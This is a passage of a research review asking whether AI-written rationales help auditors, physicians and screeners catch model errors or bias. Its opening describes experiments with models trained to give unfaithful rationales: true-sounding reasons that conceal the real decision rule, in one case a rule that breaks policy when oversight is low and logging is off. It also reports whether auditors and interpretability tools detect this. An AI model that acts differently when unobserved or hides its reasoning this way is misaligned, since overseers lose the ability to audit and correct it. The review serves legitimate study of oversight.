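In an example from the paper, the real rule leads a model to violate the policy because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The unfaithful rationale says that the user is unauthorised, the request is complex and the user's trust score is below 50. All three statements are true of the file, so a reviewer who checked them against it would find no mistake and learn nothing about the rule.

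The auditor in the experiment was a language model. It saw ten randomly chosen files with their decisions and wrote its best guess at the rule, which a second language model used to predict the decisions on the other 90 files. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when the auditor saw only the decisions, the decisions with the rationales, or the decisions with the output of the best tool for reading the audited model's internals.

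| Training | Decisions alone | With rationales | With best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rationales | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| No rationales | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Unfaithful rationales | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

(Models in the middle row still produced some text when the researchers prompted them with "because", but it was mostly empty or invented.)

Faithful rationales improved predictions by 8.8 points, more than any of the internal tools did. Unfaithful rationales lowered them by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error of roughly two points on each figure. However, other evidence suggests that unfaithful rationales misled the auditor. After reading them, it named decoy fields in 21.8% of its guesses, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance.

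If these numbers hold, an auditor who cannot tell faithful rationales from unfaithful ones would still gain on average from reading them, as long as more than about 18% of models write faithful ones (8.8 × 0.18 is roughly 1.9 × 0.82). But this average is a poor guide for an auditor looking for a concealed bias, because the biased models may be the ones whose rationales cite other factors.

The best internal tool, relevance patching, estimates how strongly each field pushed the model towards yes or no. It raised accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 points over decisions alone. Simpler methods of the same type also helped. Several other well-known techniques gave no reliable benefit, including sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features with short descriptions. Zhong and colleagues found that those techniques mostly detected which fields were in the file and their values, and gave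 little indication of whether the model used them.

Some of the advantage of reading a model's internals may be available without reading them. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions reached 78.5% on the models with unfaithful rationales, almost the same as relevance patching, although it had the advantage of searching only trees, the correct form for the rule. Every method did poorly on the most complicated rules, scoring between 57% and 61% on models trained without rationales whose rules used four fields.

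The models in *Pando* were small, the rules were artificial, and no human acted as the auditor. The auditor also had to work with the files it was given. If it could have changed one field at a time and resubmitted the file, a few attempts per field would have shown which fields could reverse that decision on their own.

### Predicting the decision on a changed case

If a rationale gives a missed payment as the reason a bank refused a loan, a reader should expect the bank to approve the same application without the missed payment. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how accurately a reader can make such predictions from a rationale. Testing for it has an advantage over planting cues, because the researcher does not need to trick the model into a wrong answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that leading models now fall for planted cues too rarely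 for such tests to be informative. That is not yet true of all models. In Young's *Lie to Me*, hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

The reader has to make each prediction twice, first without the rationale and then with it, because many changed cases are easy to predict anyway. Mayne and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

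gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If rationales raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of the 30 points that were possible, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the rationales mislead readers on average.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about topics such as heart disease, diabetes and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Five other language models read the explanations. Every model's explanations raised the readers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, a gain of 11% to 37%. This is the best evidence so far that models' explanations of their own decisions contain information about how they decide.

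The source of that information is less clear. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from content that a different model could also have written, such as the usual reasons for suspecting heart disease in a patient of that age. The remainder was small but consistent across all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage in two much smaller models by training each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other's. They found no sign of it, as each model predicted the other's behaviour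 as well as the other did.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five readers to the wrong prediction. One came from a dilemma about a self-driving car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, saying that this would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle it should have gone straight on again, and nobody could have known from the first answer that it would swerve.

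That example was not typical of the income data, where misleading explanations were no more common when the changed detail was sex, race or age than when it was something else. They were more common when it was education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they weigh the relevant factors, and that their explanations do not generally conceal social bias. This finding concerns only the explanations, so a model could still decide differently for men and women.

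Most of these readers were language models, and a busy professional may use a rationale differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also included human participants, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Odd behaviour may be harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of unexpected responses, mostly to prompts from real user conversations, and tested whether various aids helped a strong language model predict which changes to the prompt would alter them. Three tools that read activations did not help more than reading the conversation alone. When the models were trained to explain such behaviour, their explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

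Together with the *Pando* results, this weakens one practical argument for giving auditors access to internals, at least with current tools. It doesn't settle the matter, because Karvonen and colleagues barred the tools from altering the model's activations. Doing so would have come close to running the experiment whose result was to be predicted.

### What a loan officer can and cannot learn

Like the caseworker with the payslip, the officer reviewing the woman's refusal can still catch a false statement in an unfaithful rationale. But if the rationale's facts are correct, the officer may reasonably uphold the refusal, because the application is borderline and a careful lender could approve or refuse it. The officer therefore will not discover the bias, and could review every file competently while the bank kept refusing women it would have approved if they were men.

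A bank can test whether an applicant's sex affects its model's decisions by submitting the same application once as a man's and once as a woman's. Suppose it does this with 1,000 past applications, and the model gives both versions the same decision in 930 cases, approves only the man's version in 60 and approves only the woman's in 10. If the 70 mismatches came only from random variation between runs, they should split about evenly, with roughly 35 in each direction and rarely more than 43 in either. A split of 60 to 10 is far outside that range. Such testing needs only black-box access and can be inexpensive. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one of their automated investigations, with 5 to 15 experiments on a single behaviour, at about $1 to $2.

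Paired inputs can also miss what drove a decision. If the file includes a first name, changing the entry for sex may make no difference, because the name still indicates the applicant's sex. More generally, when either of two details is enough to produce a decision, removing one at a time will make both look irrelevant. Delaunay's *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) addresses this by removing details in many combinations. The models in that study return probabilities without rationales. The best version of the method recovered 89% to 100% of planted rules in which either of two triggers was enough.

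Some changes also produce cases that could not exist. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier method of altering cases created medically inconsistent breast cancer patients. A model's response to an impossible patient is little evidence of how it treats real ones, so Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real cases from the same dataset instead. A hospital could do the same with patient records, although it is much harder to change one attribute of an X-ray than one field in a form.

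The largest limitation is that somebody has to choose which details to vary. Rationales can help. If short employment keeps appearing in the rationales for refusals, the bank can submit the same files with longer employment and see whether the decisions change. But it should also vary details that never appear in the rationales, starting with those it would be unlawful to use.

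## Experiments with physicians

### Wrong advice without reasons

Physicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes without reasons, so an experiment on rationales needs that behaviour as its baseline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no such product existed and the researchers controlled them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

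| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so each difference combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez adds that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings did not affect any patient.

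In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

The radiologists in Dratsch's study had only the image to help them judge whether a suggestion was right. A rationale might have given them something else to check. But it would not help with a finding that the software never mentions, and such omissions can also mislead readers. Sánchez describes a study of ten readers from the British breast-screening service. Their median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% with its prompts. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

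### Radiologists and step-by-step rationales

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of written reasons on specialists. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

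The researchers assigned 24 of the radiologists at random to work without help. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with no rationale or a very brief one (24 radiologists)
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification (30 radiologists)
- a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale of about 190 words (23 radiologists)

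Radiologists who read the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Neither the short answer nor the list produced a statistically significant gain over no help.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Defenders of written rationales would hope for this result, but there are two reasons to doubt it.

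First, the advice itself differed. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it was right in 16 of the 20 cases, versus 15 when it gave the short answer. If radiologists accept about 90% of correct diagnoses, one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases can raise their accuracy by at most 4.5 points, and by less if some of them would have solved the case anyway. Better advice could therefore explain more than half of the 7.2 points, but probably not all.

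Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, physicians were still more accurate with the step-by-step rationale than with the short answer (P = 0.016). But the advantage was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the step-by-step rationale, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without help.

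Neither analysis is decisive. The matched cases exclude those where the model's answer varied, and its advice may have mattered most in those. Radiologists given any kind of advice got about nine in ten of the matched cases right, so the model was probably right in most of them. The matched cases therefore provide little evidence about catching errors. The regression uses all the cases but depends on its statistical assumptions. When a further analysis accounted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the short answer was significant only at the 10% level.

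The second reason for doubt is how the radiologists responded to the model's wrong diagnoses. The table shows how often their final diagnosis matched the model's, depending on whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. For the list, the table counts only the model's first-ranked diagnosis.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
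|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who read the full rationale gave the same diagnosis 30.4% of the time, no less often than those who saw the short answer. Their advantage was that they accepted correct diagnoses more often. They accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. The cases differ, so the 3.2-point gap means little, but radiologists who were testing the reasoning should have been noticeably more reluctant to accept a diagnosis with a wrong explanation.

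The step-by-step rationale looks much safer than the ranked list, whose readers gave the model's wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so physicians stop thinking of others. Another possible reason is that the model's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and only four with the rationale, and the extra errors may have been more plausible.

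Nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the advice, so the experiment cannot yield relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A rationale that cites its sources should be easier to check than one that only gives an argument. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians use such citations. They built a system called CORA, which searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook to answer multiple-choice questions. CORA showed its answer and up to five passages it relied on, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but gave no argument of its own.

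Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one did worse.

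The next table covers decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. It groups them by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
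| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, but they almost always resisted a wrong answer when no passage seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

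Physicians nevertheless had reason to give these passages some weight. In the 219 decisions that the table covers, CORA was right 171 times (78%). CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions where a passage seemed supportive (84%), and in 50 of the 75 where none did (67%). Apparent support was therefore a real but weak signal, because it also accompanied 23 of CORA's 48 wrong answers. The physicians treated it as a much stronger signal, and changed their answers far more often when they saw it.

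The physicians would have done better, on average, by accepting all of CORA's answers. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, almost five percentage points better than the physicians did with its help. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 where it was wrong. The experiment did not measure how much harm each kind of error does, so it does not show whether the physicians' independence was worthwhile.

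The link between apparent support and deference may also run in the other direction, because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge support separately from correctness and repeated the instruction above every rating, but did not randomly vary the quality of the passages. Only 48 decisions bear on whether physicians resisted wrong answers, and 23 of those involved apparent support. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is wide, from 17.2% to 52.6%.

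No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment cannot show how much the citations contributed to the gain in accuracy. Some physicians might have corrected their first answer because they had a second chance to consider it. But the results weaken the assumption that a citation protects against error by making an answer checkable. The physicians had to rate every passage before continuing, which is more checking than a busy clinic is likely to require. They still abandoned most of their correct answers that a plausible passage contradicted.

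### Lay people and medical students

Two larger experiments randomly assigned whether answers came with written reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the first, published as *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In one part, 623 people without medical training judged from photographs whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

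An image classifier diagnosed each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten diagnoses were always right and two were wrong. Some participants saw only the classifier's diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote the explanations to fit the classifier's diagnosis, so they were post-hoc rationales by a different model.

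Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, but this average combines large increases and large decreases. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

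Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, written explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right (4.8 points) and the largest loss when it was wrong (6.5 points). If those effects stayed the same for other systems, written explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). Most diagnostic software would exceed that threshold, although written explanations also make people worse at noticing errors.

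Xu and colleagues describe how a wrong explanation can be convincing. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited a difference in shape between its two halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, and the mole did look irregular, so a person who compared the text with the photograph would have found it partly true. Xu and colleagues report that explanations like this seldom invented features but often cited criteria that a mole only partly met.

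Medical students responded in much the same way. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each and paid them for accuracy. The students estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-4, and then revised their estimates. The advice was right 73.4% of the time and randomly came with or without an explanation. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

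Weighted by how often the advice was right, the net gain is about 1.9 points (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6). Khanna and colleagues report 3.2 points, but that figure leaves out the losses from wrong advice. They also inferred, from how far students moved their estimates, that students treated explained advice as 88.2% reliable when it was right and 79.2% reliable when it was wrong. Students therefore gave more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, but they trusted both too much for a source that was right 73.4% of the time.

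Among the students who were least sure before they saw the advice, explained advice raised accuracy by 13.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 14.4 points when the advice was wrong. Students who began with a firm view changed little.

### Why primary care physicians seemed to resist errors

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and found that their accuracy barely fell when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study, calls expertise a "firewall" and quotes Xu as saying that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced user may take the explanation itself as evidence.

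The physicians had a much harder task than the lay people did. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, without any patient history, and entered up to three diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI advice that was right in about 79% of cases, their accuracy rose by roughly 21 percentage points.

Physicians who were right only 11.5% of the time had few correct answers to lose to a wrong AI suggestion. When the AI was wrong, lay people with written explanations lost 21.1 points from an average of about 70%, or roughly three in ten of their right answers. If physicians lost the same share, and were also right 11.5% of the time on the photographs that the AI got wrong, their accuracy would fall by about 3.5 points. Around 38 physicians received each type of explanation, and each saw two or three wrong diagnoses, so 3.5 points would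 be three or four answers per group. The experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size.

Measuring accuracy also misses some cases of deference. A physician might first diagnose eczema, then switch to psoriasis after reading the AI's persuasive explanation. If the patient has neither condition, the physician has deferred to the AI, but her accuracy hasn't changed. When most first answers are wrong, most deference to wrong advice will replace one wrong answer with another.

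Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who were never right on a photograph that the AI got wrong. This measure depends on skill as well as deference. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 75% chance of being wrong on all of two or three such photographs. A lay person who was right 70% of the time would have only about a 9% chance of being wrong on both of the ones they saw. The finding that deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with therefore follows at least partly from the definition.

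A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and were easier to mislead. This is reasonable evidence that clinical experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but weaker evidence that physicians detect errors by examining written explanations, because physicians also gained less than students from right advice.

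Written explanations raised physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points, about eight points less than the diagnosis alone did. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the study, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. This is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.268), so the experiment does not establish that physicians did worse with explanations than with the diagnosis alone.

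The one apparent benefit of the written explanations was that physicians could better judge whether they were right. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, and the improvement remained when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which of her answers are doubtful can ask for a second opinion, even if the explanation has not helped her reach the right diagnosis.

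Xu and colleagues also varied the order of review. Half of the participants decided before seeing the AI's advice and then decided again with it. The others decided with the advice on screen and then reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy was nearly the same in both orders, for lay people and for physicians. But seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential participants, by 8.4 points on average among lay people and by 19.0 points among physicians who read written explanations.

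Because the researchers assigned the order at random, differences in skill are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison between physicians and lay people. However, the groups were small. Four types of advice and two orders left about 19 physicians in each group, so 19 points represents about four people. Among lay people, the increase was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The result is a reason to test the order of review in larger groups, but it does not settle which order is safer.

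### Persuasive rationales and expert readers

The studies so far compare advice that has a rationale with advice that has none or a different kind. A team from Seoul National University Hospital examined whether the quality of the rationale matters in a study of chest imaging, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten readers evaluated 100 cases with diagnoses and rationales from a language model.

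Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (0.54). These ratios multiply the odds, not the percentage. If readers accepted 40% of wrong suggestions, for example, a ratio of 1.71 would raise that to 53%, and a ratio of 0.54 would lower it to 26%. Applying both would give about 38%, so here greater expertise slightly more than offsets the better rationale.

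AuntMinnie describes a 50-year-old woman with a mass in her chest wall. The model diagnosed a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, but the correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality and described a well-defined nodule with strong, uneven enhancement on the scan. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed a fungal infection in a man with diabetes. Its excellent rationale led all five readers to the correct answer, after three had started with a wrong one.

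The researchers tested one setup in which the model was right in 76% of cases and another in which it was right in 27%. AuntMinnie's summary attributes the improvement to text descriptions of the images that radiologists had written for the model. But GPT-5 received the descriptions, while the older GPT-4o received the images themselves, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the descriptions. In the more accurate setup, human experts had also already found and described the abnormalities, which affects how valuable the model's advice was.

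Training level mattered in other studies too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 breast-imaging residents, advanced residents were much less likely than beginners to go along with wrong AI estimates (odds ratio 0.09). Advanced residents' confidence also fell sharply when the estimate was wrong, while beginners remained moderately confident.

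General instruction in AI may not be enough to protect physicians from faulty advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers showed some of them language-model advice with serious errors inserted in three of six cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than colleagues who saw the unmodified advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

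Specialists can benefit from reasons that resemble their own. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists reported more confidence in their diagnoses, and more trust in the system, when it explained its diagnoses in terms that dermatologists use. Greater confidence is not necessarily an improvement, but a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, also measured accuracy. The 76 dermatologists in that study scored 79.9% with AI diagnoses alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

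Expertise also has a drawback, because experts sometimes reject correct advice. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only ordinary reference sources. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 could ask it for its reasons, yet their median was still 16 points below its score. The trial did not test why, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

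The same pattern appears in the experiments in which physicians saw rationales or citations. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer's study, and CORA alone outperformed the physicians who used it, so replacing the physicians' decisions with the system's would have raised average accuracy. Physicians may therefore have lost more accuracy by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice. This is a reason to make right answers easier to recognise in rationales, but it is not evidence that physicians who read rationales will correct the system.

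### How far the experiments resemble clinical work

The experiments differ in how often the advice was wrong and in whether they randomly assigned which reasons each physician saw. Without random assignment, readers cannot attribute a difference in accuracy to the reasons with any confidence.

| Experiment | Readers | Advice that was wrong | Type of reasons assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% after the first ten images | No reasons shown |
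| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 20% to 35%, depending on format | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 12.5% | No |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | 17% | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | About 21% | Yes |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | 27% | Yes |
| Chest imaging study | 10 readers | 24% or 73%, depending on setup | No |

Some of these error rates reflect the system's real performance on difficult cases, but they are high for software in routine use. A radiologist who finds a mistake in every fifth case has reason to stay alert. If she found one in every hundred, she might stop looking, and reading the written reasons for 99 right answers might lead her to trust the reasons for the wrong one. But she would also have fewer wrong answers to accept, so the laboratory figures cannot be used to estimate how many diagnoses a hospital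 would miss.

All of the experiments used prepared cases, which probably makes physicians look less useful as reviewers than they are. In most of the experiments, the physician and the model had much the same information, but physicians in a clinic often have information that the model lacks. For example, a primary care physician who sees only a photograph of a rash has to diagnose it without the history and examination she would normally rely on.

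Prepared cases also remove the pressures of ordinary work. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit, and Chanda's physicians had 16 questions to answer in 20 to 30 minutes. Neither group had patients waiting or had to justify an override to a colleague. The participants may have read the rationales more carefully than they would on a normal shift, or less carefully because nobody would suffer from a mistake.

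None of these studies measured what happened to patients, and accuracy is a poor substitute because it counts every error equally. In the mole experiment, most of the improvement among lay people came from recognising harmless moles. That could spare people worry and unnecessary appointments, but it is a different benefit from finding more melanomas.

Participants also took part only briefly, so the experiments cannot show whether reviewers keep the skills they need to override a system. Sánchez describes one study of this problem at four endoscopy centres in Poland, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI that flags growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study compared two periods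 and had no control group, so differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop. The software also flagged growths without written reasons, and no comparable study has followed physicians who review rationales every day.

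## Experiments with evaluators, lenders and general readers

### Screening innovation proposals

Funders who choose between early-stage ideas have no test comparable to a biopsy, which can show whether a radiologist was right to override the software. A persuasive rationale might therefore influence funders more than radiologists. Researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington studied this in the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a real competition organised by MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose.

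*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 228 people did the initial screening of 48 proposals, deciding only whether each met a minimum standard and should go on to fuller evaluation. Some criteria were objective, meaning facts could settle them, and others were matters of judgement. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and gave the criteria behind each failure. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

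Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who worked without AI. On objective criteria, adding a rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. This is worrying because a matter of taste is harder to verify than a factual claim, which screeners can check against the application.

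Two versions of the results differ on whether AI improved screeners' decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a later version concludes that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Both versions found that rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI without making their decisions better than the recommendation alone did, so this finding is safer to rely on.

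Wright also reports that screeners who read rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, which "substantially" increased wrong rejections. Okoone, a technology consultancy, adds in a blog post about the study that wrong passes fell. Neither account gives the number of wrong passes and wrong rejections in each group. The two changes can cancel out: if reading rationales leads screeners to reject ten more weak proposals and ten more good ones, they agree with the AI 20 more times without being right more often.

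Okoone's post also gives second-hand rates of agreement. Screeners without AI reached the same verdict as GPT-4 in 54% of cases, and both groups with AI did so in roughly 75%. With or without a rationale, the recommendation had the net effect of producing agreement in nearly half of the 46% of cases where screeners would have disagreed. Most of the AI's influence came from the verdict, and the rationale mainly changed which verdicts screeners followed.

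The researchers also tracked screeners' mouse movements. Those who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a rationale. Lane and colleagues read this as early evidence of scrutiny, but screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may equally have been looking for reasons to support their view.

### Four experts as the standard

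A "wrong" rejection in this experiment is one that a panel of four experts would not have made. The panel is a reasonable reference for MIT Solve, which wants first-stage screeners to apply its criteria as experienced judges would. The panel's judgment is a much weaker guide to which ideas would have succeeded. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of creative work can be hard to measure even after someone puts it into practice.

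Other evidence suggests that experts predict success poorly. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a tournament in which 346 experienced managers and three trained investors forecast which of 30 Kickstarter ventures would raise more money. Their rankings correlated with the actual results at only 0.04 to 0.45. Given two ventures, the best evaluator picked the one that raised more about three times in five. The amount raised on Kickstarter is an outcome that no panel decided, though it is not the same as value to public health.

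More careful selection may not reduce errors much. *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors* follows an accelerator, a programme that funds and trains young companies, as it used three methods to choose among 3,580 submissions. Both kinds of error persisted throughout, and evaluators became more error-prone in the last period, after the accelerator had added layers of screening. Experts' opinions may also be unstable. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, use a two-wave study to challenge the assumption that scientists' ratings of early ideas are a fixed gold standard.

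As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the four experts is independently right 75% of the time, the majority decides, and a coin toss settles ties. The panel is then right 84% of the time, and a true 10-point difference in accuracy between two groups of screeners would appear as about 7 points. Random mistakes by the panel therefore make differences harder to detect but don't reverse them. They also inflate the count of wrong rejections when screeners reject more, because this panel would mark as wrong about 16 of every 100 extra rejections that were in fact correct.

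Preferences shared by the experts and GPT-4 are a bigger problem than random mistakes. If both favour proposals that resemble past winners, a screener who follows GPT-4 will look accurate, and one who backs an unusual idea will look wrong. The 2025 conference version reports some evidence that rationales led screeners to reject more high-potential unconventional proposals, but few of the 48 proposals can have been of this kind.

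So the panel is good enough to support the comparison between recommendations with and without rationales, but not the common press claim that rationales made funders miss promising innovations.

### Knowledge that only the reviewer has

GPT-4 had no obvious disadvantage in that experiment. A reviewer has a stronger reason to override a system when she has information it lacks, as the radiologist who remembered an old X-ray did. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading the AI's reasoning.

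In one experiment, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined whether hiring the candidate was correct, with weights of 1.5 for personality fit, 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned from the same ten past decisions, but the AI never saw the personality fit ratings.

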